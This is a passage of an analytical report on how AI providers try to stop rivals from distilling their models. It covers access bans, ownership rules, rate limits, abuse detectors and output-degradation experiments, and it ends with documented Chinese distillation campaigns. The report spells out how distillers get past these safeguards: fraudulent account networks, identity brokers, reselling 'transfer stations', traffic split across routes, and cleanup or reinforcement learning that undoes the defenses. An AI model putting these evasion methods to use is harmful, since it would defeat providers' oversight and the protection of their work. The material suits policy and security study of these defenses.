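Anthropic barred another competitor, xAI, in January 2026. Developers at xAI had been using Claude through Cursor, a coding tool, and found that Claude had stopped responding. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses*, xAI co-founder Tony Wu told staff that Cursor had described the block as a new policy for all of Anthropic's major competitors.

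Business needs seem to have softened the policy since then. By May 2026, Anthropic was renting computing capacity from SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* noted. In August, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated August 28, OpenAI proposed to stop supplying Cursor with models on November 12 and said it would not provide future models, including Astra. It said it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms, citing xAI's distillation and a contract that Twitter had broken after Musk bought the company. OpenAI's agreement with Cursor allowed it to cancel only within a limited time after a change of ownership.

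Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that Musk replied he couldn't care less, while a Cursor co-founder said the company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter. Within hours, Anthropic announced that it would add computing power for Claude in Cursor. Anthropic had refused to supply Windsurf based only on a report of a takeover by a competitor, yet it was now expanding supply to a tool that a competitor already owned. It may still bar xAI's own developers while serving Cursor's customers, but then it accepts a risk that it wouldn't accept with Windsurf.

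OpenAI had little leverage over Cursor. Its models handled only about 5 percent of Cursor's traffic, according to *OpenAI断供Cursor引爆编程AI洗牌*, a report by 鲍 (Bao) on a Chinese financial news site. Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). Developers can also keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys, according to IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026).

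### Blocking a country

OpenAI did not officially offer its services in China, but for a while it didn't stop Chinese developers from using its API. Many startups there built their products on it, according to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah (2024). In June 2024 OpenAI began emailing these developers that it would take extra steps to block traffic from unsupported regions from July 9, as Lin describes in *OpenAI terminates API service to China*. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* reports that no government had ordered the block and guesses that OpenAI was trying to avoid possible trouble with Washington.

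This kind of block works immediately against a startup whose servers in Beijing call the API directly, but it does much less against a developer who can route requests through another country. Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, told customers in Hong Kong that they could keep using them there, according to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*. The block also did not prevent the Shanghai researchers from obtaining o1's answers, by whatever route. They must have collected those answers after the block, because OpenAI released o1 in September 2024.

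OpenAI still restricts access by location. Its help page lists the countries where it supports the API and warns that it may suspend accounts that use the service, or offer it to others, anywhere else. A customer in a supported country can have a Chinese owner. In July 2026, OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*). All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military, but the sales are legal. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore adds that OpenAI authorizes only "certain companies" with Chinese owners, which implies that it chooses among them.

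OpenAI and Google were therefore selling to subsidiaries of Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and relying on the contract to stop Alibaba from training on the answers. This has some advantages over a ban. A subsidiary that buys under its own name has a contract, a billing record and perhaps assets in Singapore, and the provider can identify its traffic. If the provider bans it, some of its users may return under false names. But a big corporate account also makes bulk collection easier to hide, since millions of coding questions from a company with thousands of programmers would not look unusual.

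### Anthropic's ownership test

Anthropic already refused service in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but it said some groups were getting around this through subsidiaries in other countries. On September 5, 2025, it also barred organizations whose ownership puts them under the control of an unsupported jurisdiction, "regardless of where they operate" (Free Malaysia Today, *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, 2025). The rule covers entities more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from those places.

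Anthropic justified its ban by saying that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and work with the intelligence services, and that a subsidiary abroad could help build military applications. It also cited distillation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. In July 2026 Anthropic described itself as the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies wherever they are incorporated.

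If Alibaba owned all of a Singapore company that runs an online shop, OpenAI could serve the shop because Singapore is a supported country. Anthropic would refuse because of Alibaba's ownership, even if Alibaba held the company through a second Singapore company, since indirect ownership also counts.

The ownership rule is harder to apply to partial stakes. If a Chinese company owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 60 percent of the shop, its share of the shop works out to 36 percent, which is under the threshold. But it still controls the shop through the holding company. US financial sanctions have a similar ownership rule, and they would count the shop as majority-owned because they follow control down the chain. Anthropic's language about control suggests that the company would do the same.

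A Singapore company with a single Chinese corporate shareholder at 49 percent passes the numerical test. That seems the right result if one local family owns the other 51 percent. If thousands of small investors own the rest, the Chinese shareholder can probably choose the board, and Anthropic could argue that the company is under Chinese control whatever the percentage. A Singapore company would probably fail the test if two Chinese companies each owned 30 percent of it. The threshold counts ownership by companies, so if a Chinese founder personally owned the whole company, Anthropic would again have to rely on the broader wording.

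The ban also applies if Alibaba's shop buys Claude from a cloud company, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. But the cloud company opens the account and collects the payment, so Anthropic depends on it to find out who owns the customer.

Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* relayed Financial Times findings in July 2026 that Chinese companies had used these weaknesses to reach Claude. Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, had given employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions used through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. Other Chinese companies had used Claude on Azure through foreign subsidiaries. These practices broke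 Anthropic's terms but reportedly not US or Chinese law. Resellers of disguised access have gotten around the ban on a larger scale.

The rule still inconveniences large companies. Personal subscriptions are an awkward way to equip ten thousand engineers, and the company can't ask Anthropic for a volume discount or technical support. But a few thousand working accounts may be enough for distillation.

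### What refusal costs the provider

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times in September 2025 that the ownership rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $5 billion a year, so a loss of $200 million to $300 million would have been 4 to 6 percent. Accepting such a substantial loss while raising money from investors is some evidence that Anthropic takes the threat seriously. The size of the loss also suggests that Chinese-controlled companies were using Claude heavily, probably in most cases for ordinary work.

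The real cost may have been lower, because a provider with more demand than computing power can sell the capacity it denies one customer to another. Kaplan cited limited computing power as a reason for dropping Windsurf, and in May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had grown much faster than planned. A provider with idle chips would lose nearly the full value of the sale by refusing a customer.

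OpenAI has given no comparable figure for its 2024 block or for Cursor. Google and OpenAI have not said what their Singapore customers pay them, so it is hard to judge how much revenue they would lose by adopting Anthropic's rule. Each has reason to wait for its competitors to adopt the rule first, because a customer it turns away can go to one of them. Anthropic itself gained in this way when OpenAI left Cursor.

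### Releasing the strongest model to selected customers

A provider can also withhold its best model from general release. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, in a program called Project Glasswing. It was worried about hacking more than distillation. Mythos Preview can find weaknesses in software by itself and combine them into an attack, and Anthropic wanted the makers of important software to find and fix them first. Anthropic reported in *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China published on May 14, that the Firefox browser's developers had fixed more security bugs in April with the model's help than in all of 2025.

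Although Anthropic designed the program for security, it also obstructs distillation better than the other kinds of exclusion. It has no public sign-up page, so a follower can't open thousands of accounts under invented names, and a reseller can get access only if a partner cooperates or loses its credentials. The coding follower would have to send its 300,000 problems through the account of a company that Anthropic chose and probably talks to regularly. Outsiders can learn what the model found from the bug fixes that partners publish, but those fixes contain little of the reasoning behind the findings.

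The follower can still distill the models on general sale, or it can wait. A restricted release withholds a model's answers only until the provider sells that model, or a similar one, to the public, and competition pushes providers to do so soon. Two months after Mythos Preview, Anthropic was running two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. How much such delays have widened the gap between leader and follower is a separate question from how well they block access.

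Anthropic has not said how much revenue it gave up by restricting Mythos Preview. The loss will probably grow the longer the restriction lasts, because training a model costs the same however many people use it. The restriction also hurts organizations outside the program. A small hospital that Anthropic did not select could not use Mythos Preview to check its own systems, even though attackers might soon have something as good.

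Screening customers is harder once a model is widely available. The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". CNA's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) adds that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models, probably because it had no quick way to tell which users were American.

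### Whether exclusion makes followers self-reliant

Critics of exclusion say that companies learn to do without the leading models once they lose access. When xAI lost Claude, Wu told his staff that this was "both bad and good news", because productivity would suffer but xAI would have to develop its own coding models (Sherwood News, *Anthropic cuts off xAI's access to its models for coding*). Chinese companies also moved to replace OpenAI in 2024, courting its customers within days of its announcement. Alibaba offered 22 million free tokens on one of its Qwen models, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, offered 50 million on GLM-4.

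In its May essay, Anthropic answers a version of this objection about chips. It argues that China started its major semiconductor programs years before the US export controls, so the controls did not create the ambition, and that huge investment has still not produced competitive chips. The first point applies quite well to models, since Alibaba and Zhipu were building their own before OpenAI blocked anyone. The second doesn't apply, because Chinese companies have built good models, and losing API access removes only one of several things they learn from.

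A better reply is that distillation is itself a way to become self-reliant. A follower that buys 300,000 coding solutions to train its own model already intends to replace the leader's product, so a refusal is unlikely to be what motivates it. xAI, for example, was developing Grok long before it lost access to Claude. Grok 4.5 came out six months after the cutoff, but xAI had Cursor's help by then, so the release is weak evidence that the cutoff spurred xAI's progress.

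This reply holds only for companies that develop models. The Chinese startups that lost access to OpenAI's API in 2024 mostly wanted it to run their applications. Many presumably moved to Qwen or GLM, where their fees and usage data helped the developers that OpenAI has most reason to worry about. Beijing's block on ChatGPT had already reserved much of the consumer market for Chinese products, and OpenAI's cutoff added business customers.

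### Harm to ordinary users

Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access* reported that Windsurf's free users and people trying its paid plan lost direct access to the affected Claude models. European law offers little help in such cases. Constantin notes in the article on Cursor that European rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, but not those the provider drops.

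Some also suspect that providers use security as an excuse to weaken competitors. *AI Neutrality* (2026), an academic paper, points out that Anthropic sells Claude Code, which competes with Windsurf, and so had a second reason to cut Windsurf off. IDC says the same of OpenAI and its coding tool, Codex. Outsiders can't tell the motives apart because the same decision serves both. The shortage of computing power that Kaplan described is a legitimate reason to ration supply, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic cut off Windsurf in particular.

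Providers can reduce the harm a cutoff does to developers by giving notice and by letting them use their own API keys. OpenAI gave Cursor's users about eleven weeks' notice, while Anthropic gave Windsurf less than one week, and in both cases developers could keep working with their own keys. Windsurf also discounted Gemini 2.5 Pro as a stopgap. Notice and continued access through developers' own keys both make the cutoff less effective. For example, a rival that plans to collect a model's answers can do so during the notice period.

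The ownership rule has a similar problem. It bars majority-Chinese companies outside China, most of which are not trying to build a frontier model. A rule that barred only AI developers would let Alibaba's online shop use the API, and Alibaba's researchers could then ask the shop to buy a model's answers for them.

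## Rate limits, identity checks, usage monitoring and changes to the output

Once a follower has a working account, in its own name or someone else's, the provider can still cap how much the follower collects, try to recognize what it is doing, or make the answers less useful as training data. Large providers do all three to some extent, and each control also has drawbacks for honest customers.

### Caps and identity checks

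Under a rate limit, a provider refuses or delays requests from an account that has used up its allowance. If each account is capped at 1,000 requests a day, the coding follower would need 300 days to collect its 300,000 solutions through one account, but only one day through 300. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account in total, so even a strict daily cap would hardly have slowed them.

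Caps therefore depend on identity checks, which determine how hard it is to open each extra account. A provider can check an account's email address, payment card, billing address and age. If getting past those checks costs the follower $20 per account, 300 accounts add $6,000 to a token bill of at least $45,000. The provider could make accounts much more expensive by demanding company documents, but honest customers would have to produce them too. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which were the most common routes for setting up fraudulent accounts. Students and new companies also tend to have the least paperwork.

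Rate limits mostly inconvenience heavy users. A business that wants to sort a million customer emails over a weekend has to request a higher limit, and a rival that wants to distill the model can make the same request and give the same reason.

### Which company sees what

CNAS divides the evidence of distillation into four kinds.

- Prompt signals are what the customer asks for and what the model returns.
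- Identity signals include the API key, the account details, the payment method and any sign that someone has resold the credentials.
- Network signals show where a request comes from, such as an office, a home connection or an anonymizing service.
- Behavioral signals build up over time, such as the volume of requests, templates that recur across accounts, or a sudden switch to a new model on its release.

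A developer such as OpenAI sees all four when a customer uses its own API. On other routes it sees less.

| Route to the model | What the developer sees | Who holds the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's own API | All four signals | Nobody |
| Cloud platform, such as Amazon's | Little or nothing | The cloud company, which sees all four |
| Commercial routing service, such as OpenRouter | Prompts, under the service's own credentials and network address | The routing service, which has no duty to share it |
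| Routing software that the customer runs, such as LiteLLM | Prompts, and whatever identity the customer presents | Only the customer |
| Transfer station, a reseller that hides who sent a request | Prompts, mixed with other people's ordinary traffic | The reseller, whose business is concealment |

Amazon promises its cloud customers that it will not share their prompts or the model's answers with the model's developer. That promise matters a lot to a hospital or a law firm, but it may prevent Anthropic from looking for distillation in the Claude traffic that Amazon handles. Amazon can look for it, but has less reason to, because it earns money from many developers' models and doesn't depend on any one of them staying ahead of its rivals.

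Splitting the work hides its size as well. If the coding follower sends 100,000 problems by each of three routes, no company sees more than a third of the collection. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes Chinese developers doing this deliberately. CNAS proposes that companies pool coded fingerprints of suspicious prompts, so that matches would reveal a shared campaign without exposing the text. Legal uncertainty has slowed such sharing. Prompts are the most dependable of the four signals because no intermediary can hide them from the company running the model.

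### Why one request looks like ordinary use

A single prompt is rarely enough to identify a distiller. Anthropic published an approximation of one it had seen repeatedly, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, but a consultant might send the same prompt. The distillation campaigns were detectable because coordinated accounts sent large numbers of near-copies, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The Frontier Model Forum likewise notes that every common method of collecting reasoning has harmless uses. For example, a student might ask for every step of a proof to understand it, and the answer would also be good training data.

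Providers therefore monitor usage in layers. A classifier, a smaller program trained to sort text, scores each prompt for features such as a request to write out hidden reasoning. A behavioral fingerprint then summarizes an account's activity, including when it is active, how quickly it sends prompts and how closely they follow a template. Finally, the provider looks for links between accounts. In DeepSeek's case, identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and synchronized timing suggested to Anthropic that the accounts were coordinated. Anthropic then used request metadata, the technical details that accompany each request, to trace the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

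Suppose the coding follower's 300 accounts each send 1,000 different bug reports. No single account looks unusual compared with that of a busy software company. If sixty of the accounts share five payment cards and start work within the same hour, the provider has reason to investigate. But employees of one company may also share a card and start work together, so these links alone don't prove distillation. This kind of monitoring also reduces honest customers' privacy, because the provider has to keep records of their prompts and habits to compare them.

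### How many honest customers a detector flags

Even an accurate detector can flag mostly honest customers if distillers are rare. Suppose a provider has a million customers, 1,000 of whom are distilling. Its detector catches 99.3 percent of the distillers, or 993, and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, or 9,990. That is about ten honest customers flagged for each distiller caught.

In general, the number of honest customers flagged per malicious customer caught is f(1 − s) / (c × s), where s is the share of customers who are malicious, c is the share of those the detector catches, and f is the share of honest customers it wrongly flags. The two error rates in the example come from Lee's *Inference-Layer Security* (2026), which measured them on simulated sessions covering distillation and several other kinds of abuse. Lee guesses that between 0.01 and 5 percent of real requests are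 malicious, and this ratio varies greatly across that range.

| Malicious share | Honest customers flagged per true catch |
| --- | --- |
| 3.22 percent, as in Lee's test data | 0.3 |
| 1 percent | 1 |
| 0.1 percent | 10 |
| 0.01 percent | 100 |

To flag no more honest customers than distillers, the provider needs a false-alarm rate about as low as the share of customers who are distillers. Repeated checks make this harder. With a 1 percent false-alarm rate per session and independent errors, an honest customer who runs 100 sessions has a 63 percent chance of being flagged at least once. The errors are probably correlated, though, because the detector would repeatedly flag the same unusual customers, such as a company running large batches of similar requests.

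Links between accounts help because they raise the share of malicious accounts among those the provider checks. If a provider runs the same detector only on clusters of accounts with suspicious connections, and 20 percent of those accounts are malicious, it flags one honest customer for every 25 distillers it catches. That figure assumes the detector relies on different evidence from the links used to pick out the cluster. If both depend on shared payment cards, the detector adds little.

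### A detector tested on simulated traffic

No provider has published labeled records of real abuse. Publishing them would embarrass the provider and help attackers. Lee therefore wrote a simulator of a fictional AI company, in which customers and attackers behave according to chosen probabilities and the company responds with measures such as rate limits. Lee then trained a standard machine-learning classifier to label each session as benign or as one of eight kinds of abuse, including distillation. About 98 percent of the sessions were benign.

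Accuracy is a poor score for such data, since a program that labels everything benign is right about 98 percent of the time. Lee also reports macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the nine classes, so a rare attack counts as much as benign use. The F1 score for a class is 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of the detector's flags for that class that are correct, and recall R is the share of real cases that it finds. F1 is high only if both are high. The program that labels everything benign would have a macro-F1 of about 0.11.

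When the detector chose the most probable class, its macro-F1 was 0.295 and its F1 for distillation was zero. It ranked distillation sessions as more suspicious than most others, but benign sessions were so common that "benign" was nearly always the most probable class. Lee then changed the decision rule without retraining the classifier. Under the best rule, the detector called a session benign only if it was at least 95 percent sure, and otherwise picked the attack whose probability was highest relative to a threshold set for that attack. Macro-F1 rose to 0.489 and F1 for distillation rose to 0.65. Scores fell for some classes that were easier to detect, including attempts to overload the service, where F1 went from 0.62 to 0.51.

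The simulator also shows how a security team could misjudge its own detector. A real team knows only about the abusers it has confirmed, often months after the abuse. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, 64 percent of the detector's flags looked like mistakes when checked against such incomplete records, but 23 percent were mistakes according to the simulator's complete records.

These results don't show how well a provider would catch a real campaign. Lee based the simulated attackers on assumptions about how distillers behave, and the classifier then recovered those assumptions, which Lee acknowledges is circular. In the simulation, a distiller and a heavy ordinary user have similar numbers of sessions and requests, but the distiller sends 95 percent of its sessions through the API, against 25 percent for the ordinary user. A legitimate software company would be much harder to distinguish from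 a distiller by its API use. The simulated campaigns also average about twelve accounts, whereas Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000. The campaign that Lee describes in detail harvests knowledge subject by subject. Lee notes that copying a model's tool use would look very different, and the distillers that targeted Anthropic mainly wanted tool use and coding.

### What the provider does after a flag

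A provider that suspects an account can ask for more proof of identity, limit its request rate, suspend it or change the output it receives. A lower rate limit slows copying but lets a customer flagged by mistake keep working while it complains. If a rival uses 300 accounts and the provider cuts each from 1,000 requests a day to 100, collecting 300,000 responses takes ten days instead of one.

Suspension stops an account completely, but it also alerts the distiller, which can then move elsewhere. According to the joint advisory, Chinese developers' systems switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. Lee's simulation assumes that capable distillers also shift work from suspended accounts to the remaining ones, each of which can take up to three times its normal load. On that assumption, suspending half the accounts does not reduce the total volume, and a provider has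 to suspend more than two-thirds of them before collection slows. A mistaken suspension can cause an outage for an honest company that has built its product on the API.

The advisory also recommends that providers subtly alter their answers, without telling the user, when they are highly confident that a request is malicious (Hsiao, 2026, *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*). A distiller that doesn't notice will keep paying for bad training data instead of opening new accounts. However, a customer flagged by mistake won't notice either, and may put faulty code into a product. The policy would be indefensible with the detector in the example, which flags ten honest customers for every distiller, so it depends on a far more selective one.

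Altering answers also works poorly when the follower can check them, as the coding follower does with each project's tests. According to the advisory, Chinese developers have sophisticated systems for evaluating quality and detecting such countermeasures. Secretly altering answers is more promising for writing, advice and other work that has no automatic test.

### Experiments on weaker answers

Some changes to the output apply to every customer, so the provider doesn't have to identify anyone. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) sorts them into three groups. Perturbation rewords an answer while keeping its meaning. Poisoning replaces some answers with plausible wrong ones. Throttling removes the reasoning or cuts the answer short.

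Jiang had Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, answer 10,000 prompts, applied nine versions of these defenses to the answers, and trained a smaller Qwen model on each altered set. Jiang tested the smaller models on 500 competition mathematics problems, 164 short programming tasks and 80 conversations that another model scored out of ten. The table shows the strongest version of each defense, and the last column gives Qwen3-14B's mathematics score after the defense altered its answers.

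| Defense | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Student, conversation | Teacher, mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Heavy rewording | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72.2% |
| 30 percent wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60.0% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |
| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68.2% |

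Removing the reasoning was the only change that did much damage to the student, and only in mathematics. It also nearly destroyed the teacher's usefulness in mathematics, which Jiang takes as evidence of an unavoidable tradeoff. That result is odd, because deleting the steps after a model has worked out an answer should leave the answer just as correct. The deletion probably damaged many answers. If so, the student also trained on damaged data, and the experiment is weak evidence of what happens when a provider hides the reasoning without altering the answers.

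The evidence that the other defenses fail is also weaker than it looks. The student was already a capable model, and Jiang's main results don't include its scores before training. If it gained little from the teacher's answers, no defense could have reduced that gain by much. Jiang also poisoned at most 30 percent of the answers, chosen at random, while a provider that was sure a customer was distilling its model could alter every answer it sent them.

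*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether a defense works can be judged only after specifying what the attacker can do. It describes an attacker by its query budget (how many requests it can make), its data budget (how many different prompts it has) and its interface profile (what the API lets it send and see). The coding follower has a data budget of 300,000 problems, so with a query budget of 600,000 it could ask about each one twice and keep the better answer. Rate limits and identity checks shrink the query budget. Hiding the reasoning or withholding token probabilities, which many providers used to show, changes the interface profile.

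Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling, which steers the teacher toward words predicted to make a student worse. In the method's original evaluation, students lost about 40 percent of their accuracy when the teacher lost 20 percent of its own. Libon and colleagues found that simple cleaning of the collected text, with no extra requests, recovered a significant part of the loss. They also varied whether the customer could write the opening words of the model's answer, a feature that Anthropic has removed from recent Claude models.

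### Whether the damage survives further training

Nearly all such experiments test the student right after it imitates the teacher. A serious rival would then continue with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test of antidistillation sampling with that step added in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a very small Qwen model with half a billion parameters and a Llama model with three billion. The scores are average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems.

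| Answers the student trained on | Qwen, before reinforcement learning | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Undefended | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Defended, teacher 10 percent worse | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Defended, teacher 30 percent worse | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |

With Qwen, the defense seemed to work until reinforcement learning erased the difference, and Javaheri and colleagues conclude that such defenses give a false sense of security. But reinforcement learning also erased almost all the benefit of distillation. The student trained on undefended answers finished only 0.3 points above the one that had no teacher, so there was almost nothing left to protect. The Llama result, reported in an appendix, is the better test because the teacher still added 3.6 points after reinforcement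 learning. The defense removed all of that gain and more. Even so, few customers would accept a model that is 10 percent less accurate when a rival sells an undamaged one.

The team's results on hidden reasoning are more worrying for providers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide the reasoning trace and return a summary with the final answer. Javaheri and colleagues built training material from only the summaries and answers and compared it with the full traces. On the two harder sets of problems, the Llama student averaged 16 percent after reinforcement learning without a teacher, 21.5 percent with the full traces and about 22 percent with the material from summaries. A control without the summaries produced no gain, so the useful information came from them. Results were similar with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

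Summaries did make distillation less effective on easier problems, where the student scored 37 percent, compared with 49 percent with full traces and 41 percent with no teacher. A second round of training closed that gap. These results come from models of at most three billion parameters solving school and competition mathematics. A follower training a model hundreds of times larger to fix software might depend more on the details that a summary omits. Honest users also lose those details, which they could use to find where a long piece of reasoning went wrong.

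Providers could give less detailed answers, but Javaheri and colleagues point out that a mathematician needs every step of a proof as much as a distiller does. They see more promise in defenses that assess related requests together, although existing ones seem mostly to detect distillation campaigns after the fact. They also favor refusing whole subjects where the danger justifies it. Claude Fable 5's safeguards against cybersecurity questions reportedly stopped a rival from distilling its hacking skills, but they can also block professionals who defend computer systems.

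## Documented campaigns and the intermediaries that carry them

By early 2026, Anthropic had prohibited distillation in its contracts, banned Chinese-controlled customers and deployed software to detect bulk collection. Anthropic says five Chinese developers still sent Claude about 190 million requests between March and July. Most of what outsiders know about these campaigns comes from Anthropic, but other AI companies, the US government and Chinese research papers provide some supporting evidence.

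### What Anthropic disclosed

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made over 13 million of them, mostly about programming and operating other software. Moonshot made over 3.4 million and was also interested in computer vision. DeepSeek made just over 150,000. It had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning and rewrite politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to steer away from censored topics.

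In June, Anthropic wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, who lead the Senate committee responsible for export controls. It accused Alibaba of the largest known distillation attack on the company, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). In the letter, Anthropic described nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts that made over 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Anthropic Writes To Elizabeth Warren, Tim Scott* (2026).

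Anthropic (2026) followed in September with a threat intelligence report that accused seven Chinese developers.

| Developer | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
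| Z.ai | Not named | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure |

DeepSeek's July traffic averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day. At that rate, DeepSeek took roughly four hours to match the total that Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Some of this growth may reflect better detection.

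The two figures for Alibaba overlap in May and early June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Even if the later count included all 28.8 million exchanges from the letter, about 122 million would remain for the eight weeks after June 5. That is 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the period the letter covered. Either Alibaba more than tripled its traffic after June 5, or Anthropic had at first missed most of the earlier traffic.

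### How much each account sent

The 28.8 million exchanges were spread across 25,000 accounts, an average of about 1,150 per account, or roughly 26 a day over 45 days. A cap of 100 requests a day would not affect an account sending 26, but it would limit many honest programmers, because a coding agent sends a new request after nearly every step and can use up 100 in a morning.

Usage varied widely around this average, however. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or at most about 850 per account. To sustain that volume under a daily cap of 100 exchanges per account, Alibaba would have needed some 30,000 working accounts. The 25,000 accounts in the letter were probably not all active at once. If about 3,500 were working on a typical day, each of the 25,000 would have worked for only about six days. This is a rough guess, since the peak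 may have come after June 5.

Anthropic's other figures allow the same calculation for several campaigns.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot, relaying its customers' requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
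| Z.ai, extracting reasoning in June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 280 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 850 |

A per-account cap might therefore have slowed Z.ai, but Moonshot's accounts were less active than those of many hobbyists.

### How intermediaries hide the customer

Cloud platforms and routing services can leave Anthropic unable to identify a customer even when nobody is trying to deceive it, whereas transfer stations are meant to hide where requests come from.

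Suppose an engineer at the coding follower in Hangzhou wants Claude to fix a bug. The engineer sends the request to a transfer station and pays in local currency. The station picks one of its thousands of Claude accounts, removes details that might identify the sender, and forwards the request through a home internet connection in, say, Singapore. To Anthropic, the request appears to come from a customer in Singapore. The answer returns by the same route, and the engineer's next request may go through a different account.

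Lawfare describes brokers who make a business of opening these accounts. They produce fake identity documents and, where those fail, travel to low-income countries to recruit real people for in-person verification. Stricter identity checks therefore make accounts more expensive but still obtainable. Some stations also use stolen credit cards and API keys, leaving the victims to bear part of the cost.

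According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), transfer stations sell access at a fraction of the official price. They can do this by using stolen credentials or by sharing flat-rate subscriptions among many people, since a heavy user can get far more from a monthly plan than the same money would buy through the API. The US agencies behind the September advisory accuse StepFun, a Shanghai developer, of pooling employees' subscriptions and spreading its traffic across them.

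Most of the stations' customers are probably not distillers. Lawfare lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among the people who finance the stations. They want Claude for ordinary work and can't buy it legitimately in China. Their demand keeps the stations in business between distillation campaigns, and their requests help conceal those of the distillers. A provider that closes a station's accounts therefore cuts off many people who are not training a model, though they are also breaking the provider's regional rules.

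This market also helps a follower keep its access after a ban, because the station already has other accounts and its software can switch to them automatically. Alibaba used two main pools of accounts, the first with nearly 5,000. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Anthropic also found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through some of Alibaba's accounts, which suggests that the three companies were buying from the same suppliers.

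Anthropic now tries to trace a whole network of proxy accounts to one organization before acting, instead of closing the accounts one at a time. That makes sense when accounts are easy to replace, but a distiller may collect more answers while Anthropic investigates.

### Collecting answers from other people's conversations

A follower can also train on a leader's answers to questions that other people asked. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude instead of its own Kimi model, showed those customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests this way, mostly to Claude Opus models.

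DeepSeek reportedly did the same to selected customers who used its models through coding tools. Xiaomi instead saved customers' sessions with its MiMo models and replayed them through Claude to produce training data, without showing customers Claude's answers. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of MiMo to collect more of these sessions, because most of Xiaomi's requests to Claude began just as the trial was ending. The timing fits, but Xiaomi might have extended the trial simply to attract users.

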